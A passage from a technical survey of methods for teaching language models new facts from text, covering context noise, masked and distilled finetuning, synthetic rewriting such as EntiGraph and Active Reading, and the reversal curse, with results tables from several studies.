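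A longer window would include the subject's name more often, but when Zhou and colleagues tried windows of 5 to 25 tokens, recall tended to fall as the window grew. They suggest that a longer window makes the two predictions more alike, which leaves the alignment loss less to correct. They also suspect that some of the decline remains because the window is fixed, while different facts need different amounts of context. Keeping the subject's name in every window might solve this, but an editor would then have to identify the subject, which raw-text training was supposed to avoid.

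Despite its extra terms, COIN is still close to next-token prediction. Once the model can predict the passage well from its full context, $F_t$ puts almost all its probability on the correct token $x_{t+1}$. The divergence then reduces to

$$-\log P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)$$

which is the ordinary next-token loss on a short fragment. So by the end of an edit, COIN is roughly equivalent to training on the passage together with all its five-token fragments. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare it with doing exactly that, so it's uncertain whether aligning the predictions has any advantage over adding the fragments to the training text.

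### Adding noise to the context

Saito and colleagues left the length of the context alone and made it unreliable. They tried three techniques on their film articles:

- Random token replacement swaps 20% of the input tokens for random ones, while the model still has to predict the original text.
- Attention dropout randomly removes some of the connections through which the model attends to earlier tokens.
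- Sentence shuffling changes the order of the sentences each time the model sees an article.

All three improved exact match for Llama-2 7B:

| Training | 1st sentence | 2nd | 6th or later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token loss | 40.9 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 14.9 |
| Attention dropout | 58.6 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 21.0 |
| Sentence shuffling | 51.6 | 14.7 | 19.8 | 24.4 |
| Random replacement | 60.1 | 26.9 | 21.3 | 30.4 |
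| All three | 65.8 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 36.0 |

Random replacement doubled average recall and helped more than using a much larger model. Llama-2 13B averaged 36.4% with it, compared with 31.7% for the 70B model without it. Doubling the length of training also now improved recall at every position, whereas without random replacement it had mainly helped with the first sentence.

The benefit comes from the noise in the context rather than from practice at correcting errors. When Saito and colleagues left the replaced positions out of the loss, the average fell only from 30.4% to 29.3%. This fits the explanation based on shrinking gradient steps. When helpful words are sometimes missing, the next token stays harder to predict, so the model keeps learning to predict it from the remaining words.

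Even with random replacement, the 70B model scored 70.8% for the first sentence of unaltered articles and 36.0% for the sixth and later ones. Most of that gap is now probably due to the content of the later sentences rather than their position, because the model lost less than two percentage points when Saito and colleagues moved the first sentence of every article to later positions.

The gains also depend on the type of text. On medical documents, ordinary training gave 26.6% correct answers, as judged by ChatGPT. Random replacement raised this to 29.3% and attention dropout to 29.1%, but shuffling lowered it to 21.7%. Saito and colleagues had warned that shuffling could destroy context when several sentences explain one thing together, such as a medical procedure. Even on invented biographies, where every sentence stands on its own, shuffling raised recall of the last fact, the person's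 hobby, from 78.7% to 91.9% but lowered recall of the birthday, which had always come first, from 98.4% to 75.8%.

Random replacement has an important advantage over COIN because it leaves the rest of the passage, usually including the subject's name, in the model's context. But the noise can vary much less over a 25-step edit than over the roughly 100 passes that Saito and colleagues used. The questions mixed into the training also have to be left uncorrupted, because the average fell to 24.4% when Saito and colleagues corrupted them too.

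### Rebuilding a text from a masked copy

In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) put a copy of the document in the prompt, hide a different selection of its tokens each time, and train the model to write out the original. At test time the prompt contains only a question.

One of their datasets, 100 invented biographies of six sentences each, is a good test of long-range references because the person's name appears only in the first sentence and pronouns replace it after that. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 12.1% on questions about these people after ordinary finetuning and 97.1% after masked finetuning. On 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025, it scored 16.4% with no training, 37.7% after ordinary finetuning, and 98.0% after masked finetuning.

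These scores are generous because they measure the share of the reference answer's words that appear anywhere in the output, without penalizing extra words, and because Pan and colleagues report the best result from any point in training. Ordinary finetuning is scored the same way, so this can't explain the gap between the methods. The size of the gap depends on the model, though. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already reached 67.6% on the Wikipedia articles with ordinary finetuning, and masking raised this to 93.4%.

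This success is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much context causes the problem. While writing out the original, the model receives all the true preceding text, plus parts of the following text from the damaged copy. This is more context than in ordinary training, but it is different every time. Together with the results on random replacement, this suggests that varying the context matters more than shortening it. Pan and colleagues didn't break their results down by position, but an average of 98% leaves little room for a decline across positions.

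### Learning from a copy that can see the text

COIN's alignment loss is a form of context distillation, in which a model without some text learns to match the predictions of a model that has it. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, developed a version called DiSC that drops the next-token loss. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, is given a document up to some sentence and predicts the tokens of that sentence. The student, the model being trained, is given the sentence without the text before it and learns to make the same predictions.

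For example, the last sentence of the Edelman passage mentions his legacy "both in London and around the world". After reading the earlier sentences, the teacher should predict "London" after "both in". The student can match this prediction only by storing something about Edelman and London in its weights. Unlike COIN's window, the student's input starts at the beginning of the sentence, so here it includes Edelman's name.

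Padmanabhan and colleagues trained four models on 5,000 invented news articles and tested them with multiple-choice questions. They compared only training settings that lowered a model's score by at most about five points on each of three tests of general ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 20.1% of the questions correctly before training, 33.9% after next-token finetuning, and 44.9% after DiSC. For the three Qwen models, DiSC scored 4 to 8 points higher than next-token finetuning. DiSC needs one pass through the teacher and one through the student for each document, so it takes less compute than methods in which the teacher must first generate new text.

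DiSC may be less effective at teaching facts near the end of a document. The teacher hasn't learned the document, so it predicts better than the student only where earlier sentences help. If no later sentence reflects a fact, DiSC doesn't train the student to store it, and a fact near the end has few or no sentences after it. This is a limitation even though the student never relies on the preceding text. Padmanabhan and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results don't show how much this matters.

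Another version, from *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025), trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the teacher's hidden states as well as its predictions. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), students learned less on two question-answering datasets when they trained on their own text than when they trained on text written by the teacher. The difference was greatest where the document contained information that the student couldn't have guessed.

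### Training on questions before documents

All of these methods change how the model trains on the new text. Jiang and colleagues left that training alone and changed what came before it. They suspected that a model would store facts in a more usable form if it already knew how people would ask for them. So they first trained Llama-2 on articles about other films together with questions about those articles, and then trained it on the new articles with the ordinary next-token loss. They call this pre-instruction-tuning. The table shows exact match for the 7B model on questions about the new films:

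| Order of training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| All articles, then questions about the other films | 30.3 |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4 |
| Other films' articles with questions, then new articles | 45.4 |
| Questions alone, then those articles with questions, then new articles | 48.1 |

For the 70B model, the order in the third row raised exact match from 46.4% to 62.7%. This order also helped when the preparation covered topics other than film. The 7B model then scored 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 23.6% for the usual order.

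The benefit seems to come from pairing questions with articles. When trained on questions alone before the new articles, the 7B model scored only 28.6%, barely above the 27.6% it reached with the new articles alone. Within the preparation stage, the model did better when each question came before its article than when the question came after. To test whether the model was just learning which words were important, Jiang and colleagues trained it on the new articles with double weight in the loss for words that appeared in answers. This didn't help.

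It's unclear how reliable the method is, because Saito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the results. They think their training settings were probably responsible. The scores also aren't broken down by position, so the method may have improved recall of opening sentences more than recall of later ones.

If the results hold up, they suggest that next-token prediction can work for updates without a new objective. Training on the same articles with the same loss produced much more usable knowledge when the model had been prepared differently. A developer could prepare a model once and then update it with plain text as new documents arrive. But even with the best version of this preparation, the 7B model got about half the questions wrong by exact match, though the training text contained every answer.

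## Training on many rewritings of the same facts

In pretraining data, an important fact usually appears in many different texts. To teach a model the contents of one document, a developer can imitate this by having a language model rewrite the document many times, then training on the results with the ordinary next-token loss. Because only the text changes, this directly tests the weaker version of the argument, which depends on conditions like those in pretraining.

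### Five versions of an invented biography

The clearest controlled evidence comes from a 2023 study in which Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They chose these attributes at random, except for the city of work, which was determined by the employer. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, and usually named the person only in the first. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park.

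The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on the biographies alone. They then finetuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The finetuning taught the model what the questions looked like, but the model could only have learned the answers about the other half from the biographies.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
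|---|---|
| One version, standard sentence order | 9.7% |
| One version, random sentence order | 4.4% |
| Same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, standard sentence order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The model trained on one version had memorized the text, since it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. It still answered few questions correctly. It did best on the birth date, which always came right after the name, and got 33% of those questions right. A model with 682 million weights also failed when trained on a single version, even after 1,350 passes over the data.

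Shuffling the sentences five times helped more than rewording them five times, and doing both worked best. Putting the sentences in a single random order didn't help, because each person still had only one fixed text. It probably lowered the score because the birth date no longer always followed the name.

### Where in the text a fact becomes readable

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked at how the models stored the facts. They froze a trained model except for a small adjustment to its input layer, then trained a linear classifier (a probe) to predict each attribute from the hidden state at different points in a biography. If the probe can predict Anya's employer just after her name, the model has linked the employer to the name.

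In a model trained on one version, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time, close to chance, until the token immediately before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. In a model trained on five reworded and shuffled versions, the probe was nearly 100% accurate for all six attributes at the first point tested, before the text had stated any of them.

So the first model had learned something like "the person who was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications at MIT works for Meta". This shows context reliance inside the model, and training on varied text removed it. The results of a related probe, which received only the person's name, closely tracked accuracy on the questions.

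The rewritings have to vary enough that the model doesn't learn one fact as a cue for another. In another dataset, the sentence about the university always came before the one about the major, although the pair's position in the biography varied. The probe predicted the major much better once the university had appeared, so the model had partly tied the major to the university instead of to the person.

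### Varied texts about other people

Varied texts about some people also improved accuracy on questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, left the texts about the original group unchanged, and finetuned only on questions about the new group. Accuracy on the original group still rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

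A pretrained model often can't learn a new passage from a single version, as the sharp drop in recall after the first sentence of film articles shows. The biography result might suggest otherwise, since a pretrained model has already seen varied texts about countless subjects. One difference is that the two groups of biographies were in the same training run, whereas an edit comes after pretraining. The form of the text also mattered. When the researchers replaced the second group with a general text collection, the model's English improved but its recall of the biographies stayed poor.

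Mixing questions and answers into pretraining can also help without rewriting. When these covered half of the people, the model reached 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half, even with one version of each biography. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that Llama-2 learned new articles about films better after training on other articles together with questions about them.

### Generating a corpus from a few documents

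Templates can't reword a real article, so later work used language models. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. (This is not the group that compared editing methods.) Their method, EntiGraph, works in four steps:

1. Give GPT-4 a document and ask for a list of its important entities, such as people, things and concepts. For an article about American dentistry, the list includes fluoride and enamel.
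2. Choose two or three of the entities and ask GPT-4 to write about how they are related in that document. Repeat this for many combinations.
3. Train the model on the generated texts with the next-token loss, along with some general text as replay to limit forgetting.
4. Test the model without access to the documents.

The combinations make the writer approach the document from many directions. Six entities from the Edelman passage (Edelman, London, the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising, World War II, human rights and cardiology) would give 15 pairs and 20 triples, and so 35 texts. A longer document has more entities, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of entities.

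Yang and colleagues generated 455 million tokens, about 350 for every token in the source, and trained on them twice. The test had 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They added the text's title and author to each question so that it made sense on its own.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 39.5% |
| Trained on the original documents | 38.2% |
| Trained on EntiGraph texts | 56.2% |
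| GPT-4, without the documents | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 60.4% |
| EntiGraph-trained model with retrieval | 62.6% |
| GPT-4, with the whole document in the prompt | 86.1% |

Training on the original documents didn't help, even though the researchers tuned the number of passes and the amount of replay. They also had GPT-4 repeatedly rephrase the documents at different levels of difficulty. Accuracy improved much more slowly with these rephrasings than with EntiGraph's texts, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens.

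EntiGraph's accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each gain of the same size required several times as much text. Accuracy had not plateaued by 455 million tokens, although the researchers expect it to eventually.

Training gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave. This figure overstates how close training comes to reading the document, because Llama 3 8B is poor at answering questions from a document. It missed about 40% of the questions even though the retrieval system found the right document more than 99% of the time. GPT-4 got 86% right when given the document, so most of the questions were answerable.

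The trained model could also use its new knowledge outside multiple-choice tests. After instruction-tuning the model, Yang and colleagues asked it to summarize documents given only their titles and authors. When asked for longer summaries, it included more of the important points and only slightly more false claims, while a model trained on the original documents mostly added false claims.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) extends this approach from small collections of documents to pretraining. Given a fixed amount of human text, a model generates additional training text without help from an existing instruction-tuned model. The goal is better general ability rather than recall of particular documents. Synthetic document finetuning uses similar variety to teach a model a chosen claim, by training it on many documents that all treat the claim as true.

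### Study strategies that the model proposes

EntiGraph generates the same kind of text about every document. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead have a model generate study strategies suited to each document, such as putting historical events on a timeline, linking a fact to related ones or writing practice questions. The model then applies each strategy separately to produce training text.

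They compared this with other ways of rewriting, generating about 4 billion words for each method. All the training runs used Llama 3.1 8B and included 10% ordinary pretraining text. SimpleWikiQA contains 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, and FinanceBench asks about companies' financial disclosures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
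|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the type of test | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| None, with the documents in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

Paraphrasing soon stopped helping as the amount of text grew, and the gains from generated questions leveled off later. Active Reading was still improving results at 4 billion words. On SimpleWikiQA, a model trained with Active Reading matched the same model given the documents in its prompt, but that model is again weak at answering from documents. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 90.6% when given them.

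SimpleWikiQA is also an imperfect test of new knowledge, because its facts come from Wikipedia, which was almost certainly in the model's pretraining data. Some of the gain may come from strengthening facts the model had already partly learned.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether the method would still work when the model had more to learn. Adding 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the training set sharply reduced recall of the original ones. To fix this, they raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and mixed in much more pretraining text. The model always took 5,000 steps on the target articles, while their share of all training fell from 80% to 2.5%. Recall dropped as the share began to fall but had recovered at 2.5%.

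This is surprising, because one would normally expect unrelated text to interfere with learning. The result supports the weaker version of the argument, since training worked better when it looked more like pretraining. But the cause isn't clear, because the total number of steps also grew from about 6,000 to 200,000, and the mix contained more rewritten Wikipedia articles as well as more ordinary text.

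In the largest run, the researchers generated 1 trillion tokens from Wikipedia's 6 million articles, added an equal amount of pretraining text and trained on everything four times. The resulting model, WikiExpert, has 8 billion weights and scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the larger set that SimpleWikiQA comes from. The original model scored 7.3%, Llama 3.1 405B scored 17.1% and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, scored 24.9%. Scores on two tests of better-known facts rose by only 2 and 4 percentage points. So rewriting helped most with obscure facts, although the model still missed more than three quarters of the SimpleQA questions.

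Developers have since used the method in specialized fields. For example, *EVE* (2026) applied it to documents about observing the Earth from space. It selected strategies for each section of a document and prompted a model to write a new document using each strategy.

### Why paraphrasing helped in one study and hurt in another

Paraphrasing is the simplest form of rewriting, but two studies of single documents disagree about it. Saito and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase each of their film articles four times and trained Llama-2 7B on the original and the four new versions. Exact match improved at every position, but mostly for facts in the first sentence:

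| Training text | 1st sentence | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th or later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 | 14.9 |
| Original and four paraphrases | 58.1 | 12.3 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 21.9 |
| The same, with random token replacement | 65.8 | 37.4 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 28.7 | 21.8 | 37.8 |

Zhou and colleagues also trained on several paraphrases of each passage, but recall fell at every position in the passage and still declined toward the end. They suggest that the paraphrases added noise, or that repeating the same meaning strengthened the model's reliance on context. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the invented biographies, where training on five versions with the same meaning made the model link facts to the person's name.

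The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Saito and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of each text | Five, including the original | Several, number not given |
| Changes | Wording; order barely changed | Syntax and style |
| Texts trained together | 2,385 articles, plus paraphrases | One passage, plus paraphrases |
| Usual training length | 3,000 steps | At most 25 steps |
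| Practice questions in training | Yes | No |
| Measure | Exact match | ROUGE and BERT Score |

Sentence order explains why the gains were small for late facts, but not why recall fell in the other study. Saito and colleagues asked ChatGPT to vary the order, but it mostly kept the original one, so late facts usually followed the same information in every version. In the biographies, shuffling the sentences raised accuracy from 41% to 96.6%, with five wordings in both cases.

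The training budget is a more likely reason for the harm. If Zhou and colleagues kept their limit of 25 steps and used one version per step, five versions would get only five steps each. With the same total number of steps as before, Saito and colleagues' model would have had about 20 passes over each version, as well as practice at answering questions. Model size probably isn't the cause, because both groups used models with seven or eight billion weights.

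The test may also have contributed, because its unfinished sentences and ROUGE scoring both favor the original passage's wording, and training on other wordings gives the model less practice with it. This matters less when the answer is a short name or date.

These explanations are plausible but untested. One could test them by repeating the single-passage edits with shuffled paraphrases, more training steps and a judge that accepts any correct wording. Paraphrasing also raised scores in Lin and colleagues' much larger experiment, so most of the evidence so far suggests that it helps if the model trains for long enough. But in both large experiments, paraphrasing alone soon gave diminishing returns.

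### Whether the variety or the rewriter does the work

These gains could mean that next-token prediction works once the text is varied enough. Or the rewriting model might be working out how the document's facts are connected and stating the connections, so that the trained model only has to memorize them.

For facts that the text already states, the biography results support the first explanation. Putting the same sentences in five random orders raised accuracy to 70%, and the reordering used no language model that could have drawn inferences or added information.

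Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical model of how connections between facts are learned, based on the second explanation. It assumes that the language model learns only the relations written in its training text. If a document connects A with B and B with C, the language model doesn't learn how A relates to C until the rewriter writes that relation down. The mathematical model also assumes that each new text covers a random pair of entities. When a chain of stated relations links the pair, the text adds direct relations from the first entity to every other entity in the chain.

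Suppose each new text has a probability $a$ of supplying a particular missing relation. After $t$ texts, the relation is still missing with probability $(1-a)^t$. Some relations are easier to reach than others, so the formula averages over groups with different probabilities $a_k$:

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1-\sum_k \mu(k)(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible relations that the source states, $C$ is the share that chains can reach, and $\mu(k)$ is the weight of group $k$. Accuracy rises quickly while there are still easy relations to learn, then more slowly, and finally levels off. In a large collection where each entity has two stated relations on average, $C$ is about 0.63, so even unlimited rewriting would leave more than a third of the relations unlearned.

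The formula fits the measured scores well, but it is flexible enough that a good fit is only weak evidence for its assumptions. The poor results from rephrasing are also consistent with the formula, because rephrased documents add few new connections. But those documents are also less varied than EntiGraph's texts, so either difference could explain the poor results.

The model that rewrites the text doesn't seem to need more knowledge or ability than the model trained on it. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the rewriter, accuracy was lower, but it improved with the amount of text at the same rate as before. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, an 8B model scored 66.3% after training on text from an 8B model and 62.3% after training on text from a 70B model. A 70B model also did better with text from a model of its own size. Copying knowledge from a stronger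 model therefore can't be the main source of the gains.

Lin and colleagues checked whether the generated texts contained the answers to 100 test questions. Generated question-and-answer pairs contained the most answers, but the model learned less from them than from Active Reading's texts. Active Reading's texts overlapped less in wording, which suggests that variety matters as well as content.

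But even a small rewriter has the document in its prompt, and models are good at using information in their prompts. The rewriter can connect facts as it reads, and next-token training on the rewritings then stores those connections, much as in context distillation. Variety therefore seems to be enough to make stated facts easier to recall, while the rewriter probably supplies many of the connections between them.

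One of the original reasons for updating on raw text was that the text did not have to be converted. That reason is weaker because the best results come from converting the text into hundreds of others. Conversion can introduce errors, although Yang and colleagues found few when they checked 150 sentences from their corpus by hand. They judged about half to be subjective and almost all the others correct. Their source documents were fairly easy to understand, and they expect more errors with material such as complex research papers.

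### The cost of rewriting

None of these studies gives a cost per fact, but the amounts of text allow rough estimates:

| Experiment | Source texts | Generated text | Generated per source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph | 265 | 455 million tokens | 1.7 million tokens |
| Active Reading, SimpleWikiQA | About 6,000 | 4 billion words | 670,000 words |
| WikiExpert | 6 million | 1 trillion tokens | 170,000 tokens |

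EntiGraph generated about 590,000 tokens for each additional question that the model got right, and Active Reading generated about 2 million words. These figures overstate the text needed per fact, because the models also learned facts that no question tested. WikiExpert was trained on 8 trillion tokens, about half of the 15 trillion used to pretrain leading open models in 2024.

A single edit requires much less new text. At EntiGraph's ratio of 350 to 1, a 100-token passage about Marek Edelman would need about 35,000 tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li found that small models can do the rewriting well enough, and that even shuffling sentences helps. Shuffling takes almost no compute, but a program would first have to replace pronouns such as "he" with the person's name so that each sentence still made sense.

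## Reversed questions and inferences from a new fact

Rewriting a document can add connections that the original leaves out, but a raw-text update uses only the original. If a passage says that Marek Edelman worked in London, a reader can name Edelman when asked which leader of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising worked there. Language models often fail to make this simple reversal after learning the statement by next-token prediction.

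### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a name and a description that fits nobody else, such as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They divided the facts into three groups of 30. The name always came first in one group and the description in another. The last group had both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. Every fact also came with 30 paraphrases that kept its order. They finetuned GPT-3 on all of this and then asked about the first two groups in new wording:

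| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Strict marking doesn't explain the zeros, because when the name had come first in training, the finetuned model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Models from 350 million to 175 billion weights all failed in this way, and making the dataset more than ten times larger didn't help. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch, so finetuning isn't the cause. However, models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

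### Why the loss trains one direction

Let $A$ be the name and $B$ the description, and treat each as one token. The next-token loss on "A is B" is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log P(\text{is}\mid A) + \log P(B\mid A,\text{is})\bigr]$$

The reverse question depends on $P(A\mid B,\text{is})$, which doesn't appear in the loss. $A$ is only an input here. If other text comes before the sentence, $A$ becomes a prediction target too, but the model predicts it before seeing $B$.

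In the small transformer used to explain context reliance, a gradient step on "A is B" raises $Y_A[B]$, the support that $A$ gives to $B$. The answer to the reverse question depends on $Y_B[A]$, a separate number that the step does not change. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a proof by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues that this asymmetry lasts through training in a one-layer model. The forward probability approaches 1, while the reverse probability never rises above chance.

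In a deeper model, a gradient step on "A is B" could change how the model represents both $A$ and $B$. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the step doesn't do this in a useful way because the gradient is "myopic", meaning that it depends on predicting $B$ from $A$ now, not on predicting $A$ from $B$ later.

A longer passage that repeats Edelman's name after mentioning London gives the model a little more practice at predicting "Edelman" after "London". But the name already appears earlier in the passage, so the model can predict it by copying, and training does little to link it to London.

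The direct remedy is to train on both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forward and backward, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. For example, "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" would also appear as "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". This greatly improved answers to reversed questions. They argue that even training on the whole internet wouldn't remove the problem, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in both orders.

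### Reversed questions about pretraining facts

The fair comparison for an update is with facts learned in pretraining, which seem to have the same weakness. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when asked about her. This is weaker evidence than the finetuning experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

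The effect persists in newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with two questions in each direction for every fact. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when given the text that precedes each one in its article. But when they answered without reasoning first, the same models failed to answer all four questions reliably for 25% to 33% of the facts. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones.

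Reverse questions were no harder than forward ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but can't recall it. Another explanation is that the options let a model use the fact in its original direction. For example, a model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club can see "Oasis" among the options, recall where Oasis first played, and check that it matches, without needing any link from the club to the band.

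Methods built to edit a model's knowledge have the same problem. Berglund and colleagues cite a finding by the developers of ROME, one such method, that its edits work in only one direction.

### Hiding words instead of predicting the next one

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Hiding the name in "A is B" trains the model to predict $A$ while it can see $B$. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) was an early attempt to trace the curse partly to the training objective.

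Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which part of masking matters. They compared ordinary next-token training with a masked language model and with Pan and colleagues' masked finetuning, in which a left-to-right model rebuilds a text from a damaged copy. The training data showed many facts in both directions, and the test covered facts that had appeared in only one. The table gives accuracy on the reverse questions:

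| Dataset | Next-token | Masked language model | Masked finetuning | Masking, but never hiding $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | About 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | About 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | About 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the model has to be trained to predict $A$, as the loss formula would suggest, and that access to both sides of the text isn't enough. The two masking methods are harder to compare with each other, because on the last two datasets the masked language model was BERT-Large and the other model was Gemma-3 4B.

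Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether masking gives a model a single representation of a fact that works in both directions. At the point where the model answers, the hidden state for "A is B" was far from the hidden state for its reverse. With masked finetuning, a linear classifier couldn't tell whether a change in hidden state led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

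The hidden states are only modest evidence for this. A linear test can miss a more complicated link, and the states should differ anyway because the model is about to produce $B$ in one case and $A$ in the other. The zeros in the last column are stronger evidence, because if the two directions shared an entry, learning to predict $B$ should have helped at least a little with $A$.

### Diffusion language models

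A masked diffusion model starts with a fully hidden text and fills it in over several steps, in any order. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-weight model of this kind, and tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. The models had no extra training for the task:

| Task | LLaDA 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next line | 48.8% | 75.9% | 82.7% |
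| Give the previous line | 42.4% | 38.0% | 34.3% |

LLaDA's scores in the two directions are much closer, but mostly because it is worse at giving the next line. It is only 4 to 8 points better than the other models at giving the previous line. The models also had different training data, so some may have seen the poems more often.

Jeon and colleagues point out that hiding words doesn't fully explain why such models answer reversed questions better. With the name hidden, "A is B" teaches the model to recover $A$ from a $B$ on its right, but in the reverse question $B$ is on the left. In their one-layer model, the support for $A$ is $\alpha\,Y_B[A]$, where $\alpha$ is the attention that the hidden position pays to $B$. If the model encodes relative positions, moving $B$ changes $\alpha$ but not $Y_B[A]$, so what the model learns in one order can carry over to the other.

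One test used short sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its uppercase partner. When the order was reversed, a one-layer diffusion model recovered the lowercase letter 34% to 56% of the time, depending on the sequence length, while a left-to-right model scored 0%. For sequences of ten tokens, changing only how the diffusion model encoded position raised its score from 11.5% to 99.8%, so the architecture can matter as much as the objective. In LLaDA, a diffusion language model, finetuning on parent-child facts in one order steadily raised the probability of correct answers in the reverse order, although that probability stayed below the one for the forward order.

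This shared weight is consistent with separate entries. $Y_B[A]$ serves two arrangements that both require predicting $A$ from $B$, while predicting $B$ from $A$ still depends on $Y_A[B]$. *DiffER* (2026) proposes a way to treat the curse in diffusion models, so they are not free of it either.

### Left-to-right models that can reverse

The next-token loss does not directly train a model to reverse a particular fact, but the model might still learn a general rule for reversal from other facts. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, showed that this is possible. They represented each entity by a single symbol and trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on many facts in both orders and on others in only one. The mean reciprocal rank on the missing reversals was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the correct answer always ranked first. These are the best scores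 from any point in three million training steps, so they somewhat overstate the models' performance.

Real names usually take several tokens, and Wang and Sun think this causes the difficulty with reversed questions. A model combines a name's tokens into a concept in its early layers when reading, but forms the concept in its late layers when predicting, and it may never link the two representations. Similar names also activate some of the same neurons, so learning about one person disturbs what the model stores about another.

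In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the next-token loss and added training sentences with no new information. When teaching a 1-billion-weight Llama model that Alice's husband is Bob, they also trained it to answer "Alice" when asked for the wife of Alice's husband, and "Bob" when asked for Bob's name. Accuracy on questions like "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about zero to about 50%.

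The added sentences make "Alice" a target after a phrase that refers to Bob, so this result agrees with the masking experiments. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but about 10% when they were three tokens long, as expected from Wang and Sun's explanation. The method is also hard to apply to ordinary prose, because it would need a suitable sentence for every relation in the text.

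### The same facts in the prompt

A model might fail to draw an inference because it can't reason well enough or because it can't use the facts in its weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes by comparing Gemini 1.5 Flash finetuned on a dataset with the same model given the dataset, or a large sample of it, in the prompt.

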